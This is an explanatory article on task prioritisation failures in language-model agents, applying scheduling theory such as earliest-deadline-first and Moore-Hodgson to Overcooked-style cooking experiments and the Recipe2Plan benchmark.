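# Task Prioritisation Failures in Language-Model Agents

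## What it means to take tasks in the right order

A task prioritisation failure happens when an agent built on a large language model works on the wrong task first. The name comes from a complaint reported in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). People who had played a cooking game alongside such an agent complained of clear errors, including "not prioritizing serving dishes based on the urgency of the orders".

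When each order in a kitchen has a countdown, serving the one closest to running out is the right choice only under certain conditions, and a busy kitchen breaks several of them. Mathematicians who study scheduling have been working out those conditions since the 1950s, and their results give a standard for telling a bad choice from one that merely looks odd.

### The agent and its decisions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out in a game, a simulator or a set of software tools. The model only takes in and produces text, so the code describes the state of the kitchen to it and turns an answer such as "assemble the beef burger" into movements. The code may also act by fixed rules of its own, as it did in the cooking game, where the model was too slow to steer every move. When an agent goes to the wrong order,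 the model may have chosen badly, but the code may also have failed to pass on the deadline, or a fixed rule may have made the choice.

Planning, scheduling and prioritising are easily confused. Planning determines which steps a task takes. To make a beef burger, for example, an agent cooks the beef, puts it on a plate with bread and carries it to the counter. Scheduling determines when the work happens. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) describes a schedule as a statement of what each "machine" works on at each moment, where a machine can be a burner, a runway or a cook. Prioritising is choosing which task to work on next, and an agent that plans every task correctly may still choose the wrong one.

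If one worker never idles and finishes each task before starting another, a schedule is just an order of tasks. Three tasks can be ordered in six ways and ten tasks in more than three and a half million, so people look for rules to choose an order.

### Deadline, urgency, slack and importance

A task's deadline is the time by which the worker must finish it. Its urgency is how little time is left before that deadline. (In medicine, urgency means how soon a patient must be seen.) A task's slack is the time left before the deadline minus the time the task still needs.

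The most urgent task is not always the one with the least slack. Suppose a lettuce burger takes 15 steps of game time and is due at step 40, while a beef-and-lettuce burger takes 40 steps and is due at step 55. The lettuce burger is due sooner, but it has 25 steps of slack and the bigger burger has only 15. A cook who makes the lettuce burger first finishes the two at steps 15 and 55, both on time. If the cook starts with the bigger burger because it has less slack, the lettuce burger is finished at step 55, 15 steps late.

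Importance is how much the worker gains by doing a task or loses by missing it, whatever its deadline. In the cooking game, a lettuce burger scores 15 points, a beef burger 20 and a beef-and-lettuce burger 25, and the worker loses 10 for every missed order. Serving an order instead of missing it is therefore worth 25 points for a lettuce burger, 30 for a beef burger and 35 for a beef-and-lettuce burger.

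### The earliest-deadline-first rule

The oldest and simplest rule for ordering tasks is to always work on the one with the earliest deadline. Lenstra and Shmoys credit it to J. R. Jackson, who published it in 1955.

In an invented kitchen, one cook makes one burger at a time and finishes whatever he starts. (In the real game, a cook can do other things while the beef is in the pan.) Two orders are on the board at step 0. A beef burger needs 20 steps and is due at step 25, and a lettuce burger needs 15 and is due at step 60. If the cook makes the beef burger first, he finishes it at step 20 and the lettuce burger at step 35, scoring 20 + 15 = 35. If he makes the lettuce burger first, he finishes it at step 15, but the beef burger would not be ready until step 35, ten steps after its deadline, so he scores 15 − 10 = 5.

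If any order of work meets every deadline, earliest-deadline-first order does too. An order that meets every deadline may still place one task directly before another with an earlier deadline. If the two are swapped, the task with the earlier deadline finishes sooner, so it still meets its deadline. The other task now finishes when the pair used to finish, which was early enough for the earlier deadline and is therefore early enough for the later one. No other task moves. Repeating the swap until no such pair remains produces earliest-deadline-first order with every deadline still met.

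The rule orders jobs by deadline alone, so it can be applied without knowing how long any job will take. Lenstra and Shmoys illustrate this with Bob Cratchit, an overworked clerk who has no idea how long his jobs will take but can still put them in the right order. Durations are needed only to find out whether that order will meet the deadlines.

Jackson's result assumes that all the tasks are available at the start, that one worker does them one at a time, and that how long a task takes does not depend on which task came before it. The last assumption fails if the worker has to spend time walking from the chopping board to the pan. Some violations are easy to handle. For instance, when one task must precede another, it is enough to give the first task an earlier deadline. If a burger is due at step 60 and takes 5 steps to assemble and serve, the beef must be ready by step 55.

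Ordering tasks is harder when new ones arrive partway through. Suppose a cook starts at step 0 with one order, a beef-and-lettuce burger that takes 40 steps and is due at step 100. At step 5, an order comes in for a lettuce burger that takes 15 steps and is due at step 25. If the cook can interrupt the first burger, he switches at once, serves the lettuce burger at step 20 and finishes the other at step 55. If he has to finish what he started, he misses the lettuce burger's deadline. He could have met it only by standing idle for the first five steps, which he had no reason to do without knowing the order was coming. The rule remains optimal for tasks that arrive over time, provided they can be interrupted. Lenstra and Shmoys show that the problem is otherwise NP-hard, which means it probably has no efficient general solution.

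The guarantee also fails when there is a second cook. Suppose two lettuce burgers are due at step 45 and a beef-and-lettuce burger is due at step 50. If both cooks follow the rule, they each make a lettuce burger first, finish at step 15, and have the beef burger ready at step 55, five steps late. If one cook starts with the beef burger while the other makes both lettuce burgers, they serve everything by step 40. This matters for the complaint about the cooking game because the agent in that game shared the kitchen with a person.

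The best-known result for work that keeps arriving comes from computing. In 1973 Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, studied computers that control equipment, for example by keeping an antenna pointed at a spacecraft. Each task there comes round at a regular interval T, needs a fixed running time C, and must finish before its next request. The tasks do not depend on one another, and the computer may break off one to run another. A task thus takes up a share C/T of the computer's time. Liu and Layland proved that running the task with the nearest deadline meets every deadline if and only if the shares add up to no more than 1:

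C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₘ/Tₘ ≤ 1

The "only if" holds because no computer can do more than an hour's work in an hour. The "if" is the stronger claim, because it means that ordering by deadline wastes none of the computer's capacity. Liu and Layland compared this with fixed rankings, in which one task always goes before another. With many tasks, even the best fixed ranking guarantees that deadlines are met only up to a load of about 70%. In one of their examples, three tasks recur every 3, 4 and 5 units of time, and the first two need 1 unit each. The third can take at most 1 unit under a fixed ranking, but slightly more than 2 under the deadline rule. A kitchen habit like "beef before lettuce" is also a fixed ranking and has the same weakness.

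A language model takes time to return a decision, and the discussion so far leaves out this latency. In the two-order kitchen, the beef burger has 5 steps of slack, so if the cook stands idle for 6 steps waiting for an answer, the beef burger misses its deadline even if the answer is right.

### Too many orders

Both theorems concern work that can be ordered to meet every deadline. Under overload, no order can do this, and the earliest-deadline-first rule can perform very badly.

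A cook has three orders at step 0. A beef-and-lettuce burger takes 40 steps and is due at step 40, a lettuce burger takes 15 and is due at step 45, and a beef burger takes 20 and is due at step 50. If the cook makes the most urgent order first, it is served on time at step 40, but only 5 steps remain for the lettuce burger and 10 for the beef burger. The cook earns 25 points for the first order and loses 10 for each of the two missed ones, for a total of 5. If the cook skips the most urgent order instead, the lettuce burger is served at step 15 and the beef burger at step 35, for a total of 15 + 20 − 10 = 25 points.

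The cook could finish any one of the orders on time, since their slacks are 0, 30 and 30 steps. The overload shows only when he adds up the work. In *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs*, Menezes and Plaxton (2026) test for this by subtracting from each deadline all the work due by then. If any result is negative, the tasks cannot all be finished on time. Here the results are 40 − 40 = 0, 45 − 55 = −10 and 50 − 75 = −25.

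Jackson's rule still minimises the maximum lateness in this kitchen, meaning the delay of the most delayed task. If late burgers still counted, the cook who went by deadline would finish at steps 40, 55 and 75, and his worst delay would be 25 steps. Leaving the big burger until last would make it 35 steps late. For a clerk with patient clients, that could be a good reason to work in deadline order. In the game, however, an expired order is gone, so being one step late is as bad as being thirty steps late.

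If the aim is to miss as few deadlines as possible, there is an exact method, the Moore-Hodgson algorithm. Menezes and Plaxton trace it to a supplement in a 1968 paper by Moore, who attributed it to T. J. Hodgson and gave no separate proof. Several people have since supplied one, among them Cheriyan, Ravi and Skutella (2021), in *A simple proof of the Moore-Hodgson Algorithm*, who needed three pages. It goes like this:

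1. Sort the tasks by deadline, earliest first, and start an empty list of accepted tasks.
2. Add the next task to the end of the list.
3. If that task would now finish after its deadline, strike out the longest task on the list, whether that is the new one or one accepted earlier.
4. Return to step 2 until no tasks are left to consider. Then do the accepted tasks in list order, and do the others afterwards or not at all.

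In the three-order kitchen, the cook first accepts the beef-and-lettuce burger, which would finish at step 40. The lettuce burger would then finish at step 55, past its deadline of 45, so he drops the longest task, the beef-and-lettuce burger. The lettuce burger now finishes at step 15 and the beef burger at step 35, and he keeps both. He misses one order, which is the fewest possible.

Moore-Hodgson removes the longest task, even if it is the most urgent. *Basic Scheduling Algorithms for Single Machine Problems*, a teaching handout, explains that this keeps the total time of the accepted tasks as small as possible, which leaves the most room for later tasks. One exercise in the handout has five jobs that take 7, 8, 4, 6 and 6 units of time and are due at 9, 17, 18, 19 and 20. In deadline order, the first two jobs finish on time and the other three finish late. With Moore-Hodgson, the third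 job brings the total to 19, one unit past its deadline, so the method removes the 8-unit job. The fourth job fits. The fifth brings the total to 23, three units past its deadline, so the method removes the 7-unit job, although it was the first one accepted. The two most urgent jobs have now been removed, and the other three finish on time, at 4, 10 and 16.

Moore-Hodgson maximises the number of tasks finished on time, though, without accounting for their value. Suppose a lettuce burger takes 15 steps and is due at step 20, and a beef-and-lettuce burger takes 40 steps and is due at step 45. Only one can be on time. The algorithm drops the longer one, which leaves 15 − 10 = 5 points, while making that burger instead would earn 25 − 10 = 15. Choosing which tasks to drop is much harder when their values differ. Even when every task has the same deadline, it is the knapsack problem of packing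 the most valuable load into a bag of limited size, which Lenstra and Shmoys list as NP-hard. This hardly matters for three burgers, because a program can simply try all six orders.

### When waiting costs something but nothing expires

Some tasks have no deadline but incur a growing penalty until they are finished. Smith's rule, also known as the weighted shortest-processing-time rule, orders these tasks by w/p, highest first, where the weight w is the penalty per unit of time until the task is finished and p is the task's duration. If the weights are equal, the shortest task comes first.

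The proof is another swap, applied to two neighbouring tasks, i and j. Putting j first delays i by the duration of j, which adds wᵢ × pⱼ to the total weighted completion time. Putting i first delays j by the duration of i, which adds wⱼ × pᵢ. So i should go first whenever wᵢ/pᵢ is at least as large as wⱼ/pⱼ. The rule's order gives the lowest possible total, and *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026) adds that the reverse order gives the highest.

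In the kitchen, w/p is points per step, which is a good guide to what to give up under overload but doesn't account for when an order will expire. The lettuce burger brings 15/15 = 1 point per step, the beef burger 20/20 = 1, and the beef-and-lettuce burger 25/40, or about 0.6. Ranking by this ratio works well in the three-order kitchen, where the big burger goes last and the cook scores 25. In the two-order kitchen, the beef and lettuce burgers tie, so the ratio can't separate the sequence that scores 35 from the one that scores 5. Adding the 10-point penalty to each burger's value makes things worse, because the lettuce burger then ranks first (25/15 against 30/20) and the cook loses the beef order.

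### Out-of-order choices and ordering errors

A choice is out of order if the agent works on one task while another with an earlier deadline waits. An ordering error is a choice of next task that lowers the best result still reachable, and regret is the size of that drop, measured here in points. The two invented kitchens include choices that are only out of order, only ordering errors, both, and neither.

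| Kitchen | Order the cook starts with | Out-of-order choice? | Best score still reachable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders | Beef | No | 35 | 0 |
| Two orders | Lettuce | Yes | 5 | 30 |
| Three orders | Beef-and-lettuce | No | 5 | 20 |
| Three orders | Lettuce | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Three orders | Beef | Yes | 25 | 0 |

An observer can identify an out-of-order choice from the countdowns alone, but to identify an ordering error they also need to know how long each burger takes, what each is worth and what the other cook is doing. In the three-order kitchen, following the countdowns seems sensible but loses 20 points. A cook who starts with the beef burger loses none, even though two other orders are more urgent.

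The complaint from the cooking game describes out-of-order choices. Those choices may well be ordering errors too, but the countdowns alone can't establish that. Suppose a player sees the agent walk past an order with 5 steps left. If the finished burger was on the counter, two steps from the serving hatch, the agent needlessly lost points. But if the beef was still raw, the order was already lost, and working on it would only have taken time from the next one.

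## A cooking game with human partners

People who played the cooking game could see almost everything the agent did, but not why. Zhang and colleagues had a person and an agent each control a chef in the same kitchen and fill burger orders together for 500 time-steps. The screen showed where the other chef was, what it was carrying, how far the beef had cooked and how much time each order had left.

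### The kitchen and the experiment

The game is a hard version of Overcooked, a video game that researchers often use to study teamwork between people and machines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who reused the kitchen for a follow-up, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, report that each step lasts a quarter of a second. A whole game lasts about two minutes.

A lettuce burger needs chopped lettuce and bread, a beef burger needs cooked beef and bread, and a beef-and-lettuce burger needs all three. Beef left in the pan too long burns and starts a fire. Missing an order loses 10 points, and so does serving a burger that nobody ordered. A chef who finishes a burger just too late loses 10 points for the missed order and would lose another 10 by serving it, unless a second customer wants the same burger. An agent that walks past the serving hatch with a finished burger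 may be avoiding that second penalty.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. They were studying how a person and an agent work out each other's intentions, and the complaint about urgency came up in participants' answers to open-ended questions. They built two versions of the agent, only one of which had a module that used the language model to infer what the partner was trying to do. They also varied who could send messages: both players, only the person, only the agent, or neither. An agent that could send messages might write "I will make the next BeefBurger," but otherwise the person could judge its intentions only from its movements.

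Partner inference made no significant difference to the teams' scores, but it helped people feel that they understood the agent and that it understood them. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower. Most participants thought that talking added to their workload, which is plausible because the game lasts only two minutes and the beef can burn. The commentary *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) uses these results to argue that good teamwork depends on both sides adapting to each other, which doesn't require an agent to have a theory of its partner's mind.

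### How the agent chose an order

For most of the game, the language model was not choosing anything. Ordinary code ran the chef, and the model could step in from time to time:

1. By default, the program takes the order with the least time left, which is the earliest-deadline-first rule.
2. It checks which ingredients are ready and picks the next job, such as cooking beef, assembling a burger, serving it or putting out a fire.
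3. Path-finding code turns that job into single moves.
4. Every 25 steps, the program sends a description of the game to GPT-4o mini, a small and fast model from OpenAI. The model can leave the program alone or name another order, and the program then makes that one instead.

Since 25 steps is about six seconds, the model had roughly twenty chances to intervene in a game.

Zhang and colleagues also used prompts that drew the model's attention to the order with the least remaining time. In the 2025 version, they explained that less remaining time means "higher urgency" and that the most urgent tasks belong at the top of the model's list. A lack of information about deadlines is therefore unlikely to explain why the agent neglected urgent orders.

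The model did lack other information, at least in 2025. Its instructions described beef as done "after a certain time" but didn't give the time. The description of the kitchen counted the objects in it (one lettuce burger, two empty plates, eighteen free counters) but left out where they were. The model could read urgency directly from this information, but to work out slack, it would have had to use the game's history to estimate how long each burger takes.

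### What the complaint can show

Zhang and colleagues took the complaint as a sign that the language model was weak at planning. They may be right, but their evidence is limited. They don't report how many participants complained, and they didn't go through the game logs order by order to see what the agent was doing when an urgent order expired.

The complaint is also puzzling because, by default, the program did what the players wanted. Something must have taken the agent away from the most urgent order, or the default itself looked wrong to the players.

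The explanation closest to Zhang and colleagues' own is that the model wrongly overrides the program by naming a later order, and the urgent one expires even though the program could still have served it.

The model may also have chosen well, but too late. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o mini took about two seconds, or eight steps, to answer. If it was equally fast in 2024, its next answer arrived 25 steps after the first, so a choice based on one snapshot of the kitchen could still be steering the agent 33 steps later. By then, an order with 30 steps left in the snapshot would be gone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, report an extreme case from an earlier, soup-making version of the game. At the start, they asked an agent running on a small model to make a particular soup, and it kept making that soup after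 the order had left the list.

Skipping the urgent order may have been sensible, if it was already too late to save.

Or the agent may have left the order to its partner. This is quite plausible because the 2025 prompts instruct the model to infer whether the human prefers orders with the least or the most time remaining, so that it can decide which orders to focus on itself. A model that concluded its partner takes the urgent orders was supposed to work on something else. If the partner was busy with lettuce, both chefs would ignore the urgent order, each with some justification. In the games without messages, the agent could not tell the player what it was assuming.

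Finally, the fixed rule may be at fault. When there are too many orders, always taking the one with the least time left can mean working on an order that can't be finished in time. A player might see the agent put raw beef in the pan for an order about to expire while a finished burger for the next order sat on the counter. The player could reasonably complain that the agent wasn't serving dishes by urgency, even though the program was following the deadlines exactly and the model's only failure was not intervening.

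| Explanation | What the log would show | Is it an ordering error? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad override | The model named a later order although the agent could still have served the urgent one | Yes, if it cost points |
| Decision out of date | The choice was best for the snapshot, but no longer when the program acted on it | Yes, because of latency |
| Sensible skip | The urgent order needed more time than it had left | No |
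| Division of labour | The partner was already making the urgent order, or had been taking such orders all game | Not if the partner could finish it |
| Fixed rule | No override was in force, and the program was working on a lost order | Yes, if another order needed the time |

Telling these apart requires a log of what the model received and when, what it answered, when the answer arrived, and how long the program kept following that answer. The log must also include the state of every half-made burger and the partner's actions. A researcher could then use it to work out the regret of each choice.

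Zhang and colleagues must have recorded much of this, because they calculated each player's contribution by tracking who did the essential steps for each burger, such as cooking the beef, fetching a plate and serving. But this measure covers only the burgers that a team served, so it omits orders that both chefs abandoned.

Other researchers have analysed their logs in more detail. Liu and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's actions were useful, counting an action as useless if it was invalid or if the delay had made it impossible to carry out. When a large model chose every action, only 27% of its attempts to serve a soup were useful. A small, faster model reached 85%, and a combination of the two reached 100%. This is good evidence about latency, but it doesn't quite answer the question about urgency, because serving a soup can count as useful even while a more urgent one waits.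 *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments in a web browser, reports how many dishes the person and the agent each delivered. People delivered a growing share over time while the team's score stayed about the same. Such a change in who does what would matter a good deal for the division-of-labour explanation.

Another test, which takes less work than analysing logs, is to switch the model off and have people play with the fixed-rule program alone. If they complain just as much, the model's planning isn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test in 2024 or in the follow-up.

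### The fixed-rule program on its own

In a 2025 test without a partner, a single chef ran the kitchen and the program scored 65 points. It earned 95 from burgers and lost 30 for three missed orders.

Zhang and colleagues then let 28 language models take its place, choosing each job directly, for 20 games per model. All of them did worse than the program, and only five finished above zero. GPT-4o came closest with 46.00 points, while GPT-4o mini scored 24.50. Some small models gave quick but useless answers. Models that reason at length before answering gave useful answers too slowly, and o3-mini, which needed about five seconds per decision, finished on −20.50.

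Missed orders are a poor measure of skill here. Models that never moved the chef missed four orders per game, only one more than the program, which was the best player. The difference is presumably so small because serving an order makes room for a new one.

The group's new design, DPT-Agent, returns to the 2024 arrangement and extends it. It is named after dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The fixed-rule program fills the fast role and the language model the slow one. The model can give the program a list of orders to make, or conditional instructions such as "cook beef whenever there are fewer than three pieces ready or in the pan". The model also separately reviews the game so far and writes itself short guidelines, without holding up the chef. Another module infers the partner's habits. If the model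 finds no changes to make, it returns an empty list and the program carries on with the order that has the least time left.

With a single chef and no partner to think about, this design amounts to the fixed-rule program plus a model that may interfere with it. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 15 models, and all of them scored below the program's 65. DeepSeek-R1-70b scored highest, at 60.00, and Llama3.3-70b scored lowest, at −10.00.

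GPT-4o mini, the model from the 2024 study, scored 21.00. If the program inside DPT-Agent is the same one that scored 65 alone, consulting the model lowered the score by 44 points. With the model's advice, the chef acted in 93% of the steps instead of 90%, but it earned 3.50 points per job instead of 5.59.

This result is the best available support for Zhang and colleagues' reading of the complaint. No human partner was present, so a hidden division of labour can't explain the loss, and a sensible skip wouldn't lower the score. The remaining explanation is that the overrides were bad or late. They may not have put the orders in the wrong sequence, though, because the model could also have wasted the chef's time by having it cook beef that nobody needed.

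The slower models scored best, which is also suspicious. The two best results came from DeepSeek-R1-70b, which took 9 seconds to answer, and QwQ-32b, which took 15. Llama3.3-70b and two of the Qwen models answered in 1 to 2.5 seconds and scored near zero or below. Zhang and colleagues see this as a success for their design, since it lets slow models turn good reasoning into points. But a slow model also interrupts a good program less often, which could explain its higher score. The paper doesn't report how many times each model overrode the program, so either explanation could be right.

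### Scripted partners

The results look much better for the new design when it is compared with other ways of using a language model. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent three kinds of scripted partner: one that only prepared beef, one that only prepared lettuce, and one that only assembled and served burgers. They compared DPT-Agent with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and with Reflexion, which adds reflection on past failures.

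| Model | ReAct | DPT-Agent without partner inference | Full DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | −43.00 | 65.83 | 55.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | −6.58 | 50.00 | 52.92 |
| GPT-4o | 35.67 | 18.67 | 39.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.17 | 70.33 | 61.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-671b | 20.67 | 56.67 | 74.33 |
| Average of all 17 models | 11.77 | 44.23 | 46.63 |

o3-mini-high improved most dramatically, gaining more than 100 points. Faster thinking can't explain the gain, because the model took 39 seconds to answer under ReAct and still took 35 under the new design. If these games lasted 500 steps, like the ones with people, it had time for about three answers in each. The agent contributed nothing to the burgers the team served under ReAct, but did 68% of the essential steps under DPT-Agent without partner inference.

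The likely reason is the difference in instructions. Under ReAct, the model had to supply "enough assigned tasks to keep the agent busy", while under DPT-Agent it could leave the program in its default mode. So while o3-mini-high was thinking, the ReAct chef stood idle and the DPT-Agent chef kept making burgers, earliest deadline first. That is an advantage of the new design, but it is little evidence that the model had become better at choosing between orders. Zhang and colleagues give no score for the program alone with these partners, though they acknowledge that DPT-Agent has trouble consistently beating it.

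Partner inference also contributed little to GPT-4o mini's gain from −6.58 to 52.92. The module added less than 3 points, with a standard error of 5 to 6 on each score. It raised DeepSeek-R1-671b's score by almost 18 points but lowered o3-mini-high's by more than 10.

In one game, a version of o3-mini wrote itself the guideline to "prioritize orders with minimal remaining time to prevent missed orders". This is good advice, but the program was already following it by default.

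### Human partners again

Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 university students for the experiment with people and again ended up with 68 valid participants, 36 on the kitchen map from 2024 and 32 on a new one. Each student played two games with each of four agents, which looked the same except for the colour of their hats, then ranked the agents by how well they cooperated and by personal preference. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini. This time the ReAct and Reflexion agents were also built on the fixed-rule program.

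An agent received 4 points for each first-place ranking and 1 point for each last-place ranking. If everyone had ranked the agents at random, each agent would have received about 90 points on the first map and 80 on the second.

| | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without partner inference | Full DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1: team score | 99.03 | 97.78 | 103.19 | 111.53 |
| Map 1: ranking for cooperation | 88 | 79 | 86 | 107 |
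| Map 1: ranking for preference | 88 | 80 | 91 | 101 |
| Map 2: team score | 115.00 | 119.67 | 152.03 | 160.63 |
| Map 2: ranking for cooperation | 65 | 78 | 94 | 83 |
| Map 2: ranking for preference | 63 | 73 | 95 | 89 |

On the first map, the lead over ReAct shrank to 12.5 points. It had been 59.5 for the same model on the same map with scripted partners, when ReAct ran without the fixed-rule program. The change fits the idea that the program had supplied most of the advantage, although people are more flexible partners than scripts and may have covered for a weak agent. The second map is harder to explain that way. The full DPT-Agent beat ReAct there by more than 45 points even though both had the program, so how the model intervened must have mattered too.

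Zhang and colleagues call the benefit of partner inference significant. Scores were 8 to 9 points higher with it on each map, a difference about as large as their standard errors. Every student played with both versions, so comparing each student's own scores could be more precise, but the published scores don't include that comparison. The 2024 study, with the same number of valid participants, found no significant effect, and a small benefit would be consistent with both results.

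On the second map, people preferred the agent without partner inference, even though it scored lower than the full version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people liked a partner who does more of the work, since this agent did 62% of the essential steps and the full version did 59%. Players' opinions of an agent, including complaints about urgency, are therefore not always a reliable guide to its effect on the score.

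The follow-up doesn't show whether the complaint went away. By then, Zhang and colleagues were telling the model that it is better to skip an order if there isn't enough time left to prepare the ingredients. A model that followed this advice well would sometimes make more out-of-order choices, and players who judge by the countdowns might then complain more even though the agent had improved. The group recorded the games for playback, but describes using the recordings only to check that participants had taken part properly. They could also show which orders the agent left and what state the burgers were in.

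### Other studies of the game

Players who can talk to the agent can also point out the urgent order themselves. Liu and colleagues tested this with hints such as "Alice Soup is about to timeout!", from which the agent has to work out that it should cook Alice's soup. Their agent combined a large model that interpreted messages, a small one that chose jobs and a script that carried them out. It succeeded with 90% of the hints, compared with 60% for the two versions that relied on only one of the models. When 60 volunteers played with all three agents, the combined one also had the highest average score on all four maps. Players could speak to the agent or pause the game to type, which may be why talking was less of a burden for them than for Zhang and colleagues' participants.

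In *DPMT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the same soup game without messages and reported a far larger benefit from partner inference. Their agent infers what its partner knows about the game, then the partner's style of play, then the partner's next action. With a person who played by a fixed strategy, it scored 104 on the busiest map, and 9 without these inferences. But Liu and colleagues' agent, which had no messages to interpret in this test, scored 87 on the same map. An agent can evidently do quite well there without modelling its partner, so the version that scored 9 was probably also weak for other reasons. Thirty people who then played with the agents in their own way rated the full version about 4 out of 5 and the reduced one about 2. Neither the scores nor the ratings separate the agent's choice of order from everything else it did.

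More recent experiments with people have moved further from the setup that produced the complaint. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a language model to write decision rules in advance, and 20 volunteers played alongside the finished rules. The experimenters left out an agent that consults a model before every action, because it was too slow for people to play with. Since the rules were already written, any bad choice of order would have to come from the rules themselves and not from a delay in consulting the model. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 participants, but its agents were trained on the game and contained no language model. After each game, players rated statements about whether the agent adapted to them, got in their way or was frustrating. None of the statements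 was about which task the agent did first.

*CoWork-X* (2026) continues the burger game without people. Two agents share the kitchen for 500 steps with up to four orders open at once, which makes choosing between orders more demanding. Since both partners are programs, a researcher could in principle log both agents' reasons for each choice.

The best sequence for serving orders also depends on the scoring. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses a version with burritos that gives a bonus for serving orders in the sequence listed, and the prompt describes the first order on the list as the highest priority. Serving the second order first forfeits that bonus, even if both customers have plenty of time, whereas the same choice would lose no points in the burger game.

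The models in the 2024 and 2025 experiments are old by now, and newer ones may well choose better. *DuoCook* (2026) tested five vision-language models in 20 kitchens inspired by Overcooked and stopped the clock while they were thinking. They completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders, and the two strongest did better than a scripted player that had information the models lacked. No model beat the fixed-rule program in the 2025 burger kitchen, but the clock kept running in that experiment. The script in *DuoCook* was also only meant to show that the orders were achievable, and each model played each map once. The same model controlled both chefs in each game, so it never had to guess what its partner was doing.

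## Planning several recipes at once

In the burger kitchen, the clock kept running while the model was thinking, so a late answer and a bad answer could look the same. Other researchers have built cooking tests in which time passes only when the agent acts, so slow thinking can't be the reason a model puts the steps in a bad order.

The agent in these tests has one or more dishes to make, usually with no customers or expiring orders. If it schedules the work well, it finishes sooner or avoids ruining the food.

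### Steps that cannot wait

*Haste Makes Waste* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Recipe2Plan, a test in which one simulated cook has to make two recipes in the shortest possible time. The test combines 29 recipes from a cooking website into 65 pairs. The average recipe has 13 steps. Some steps, such as chopping, keep the cook busy, while others, such as boiling water, leave the cook free to work on something else once they are started.

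Some steps depend on earlier ones, and both dishes may need the same stove. An average recipe also has about three time limits between steps, which require the next step to begin within a few minutes of the previous one finishing. For example, melted butter must go on the potato before the butter sets. The run ends if the agent breaks one of these limits.

The cook creates the time limit on a step by finishing the step before it, whereas a burger order has a deadline whatever the cook does. Until someone heats the oil, there is no hurry to start frying. The earliest-deadline-first rule therefore can't help the cook decide whether to turn on the stove, because frying has no deadline yet.

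One pair is vada, an Indian snack of ground chickpeas fried in oil, and a dish of daikon radish, cabbage and bacon. The cook needs 24 minutes to blend, slice, mix and shape the ingredients before frying the vada. The oil takes 5 minutes to heat and needs no attention during that time, but the cook must start frying within the next 5 minutes.

GPT-4o heated the oil first, which was too early. Heating takes none of the cook's working time, and he can blend the chillies meanwhile, but the oil is hot at minute 5 and frying must begin by minute 10. The vada can't be ready to fry before minute 24, so it has a slack of 10 − 24 = −14 minutes as soon as the oil goes on. Wu and colleagues point out that in a real kitchen the oil might also catch fire.

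The calculation that avoids this is short. Suppose the preparation still needs r minutes, the oil takes a minutes to heat, and the cook may leave it hot for at most g minutes. If he starts heating it s minutes from now, he must begin frying by s + a + g, which can't be earlier than r. So

s ≥ r − a − g

For the vada, this gives 24 − 5 − 5 = 14. If the cook turns on the stove between minutes 14 and 19, the oil is hot in time and doesn't sit too long. A cook can use slack to work out how late he can start a task, but here he also needs to know how early he can start it.

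The other dish provides something better to put on the stove at the beginning. Bacon needs 10 minutes of unattended cooking, and the recipe sets no limit on how long it may stand afterwards. The following plan keeps every limit and never needs the stove for two things at once:

| Minutes | What the cook does | What is on the stove |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Lays the bacon in a pan | Nothing |
| 3–22 | Makes the vada mixture | Bacon, until minute 13 |
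| 22–27 | Shapes the vada | Oil, heating |
| 27–42 | Prepares the radishes and cabbage | Vada, frying |
| 42–47 | Serves the vada | Nothing |
| 47–55 | Cuts the onions | Nothing |
| 55–63 | Cuts up the bacon, then waits 3 minutes | Onions |
| 63–79 | Adds the other vegetables, seasons and serves | Vegetables, until minute 77 |

Doing the steps one after another would take 114 minutes. This plan takes 79, although the stove is empty several times, including for 9 minutes just before the oil goes on. Heating the oil during that gap would not save any time, because the shaping still has to come before the frying.

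GPT-4o made an ordering error under the definitions used for the burger kitchen. It could have completed both dishes until it turned on the stove, after which it could complete only one. The error wasn't an out-of-order choice, since no other task had an earlier deadline.

### What went wrong in Recipe2Plan

Wu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 as ReAct agents: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o did best, and its results show how much the time limits matter.

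| Conditions for GPT-4o | Pairs of recipes completed | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| No time limits between steps | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Time limits | 21.5% | 64.0% |
| Time limits, with every constraint spelled out | 27.7% | 60.6% |
| The same, but told to put feasibility before speed | 49.2% | 85.7% |

In the first two conditions, the model had to work out which steps run unattended, which depend on others and which need the same equipment. Giving it this information helped only slightly, so misreading the recipes was not the main problem. When Wu and colleagues also listed the actions available at each moment, the success rate hardly changed, so finding something to do next was not the main problem either.

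The change in priorities, an instruction to finish the recipes one by one, raised the number of pairs GPT-4o completed from 18 to 32 out of 65. Working this way removes most of the opportunities to start something too early, but it makes dinner take longer to cook. The improvement is good evidence that the model could carry out many of these recipes and failed because it tried to combine them, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at combining them.

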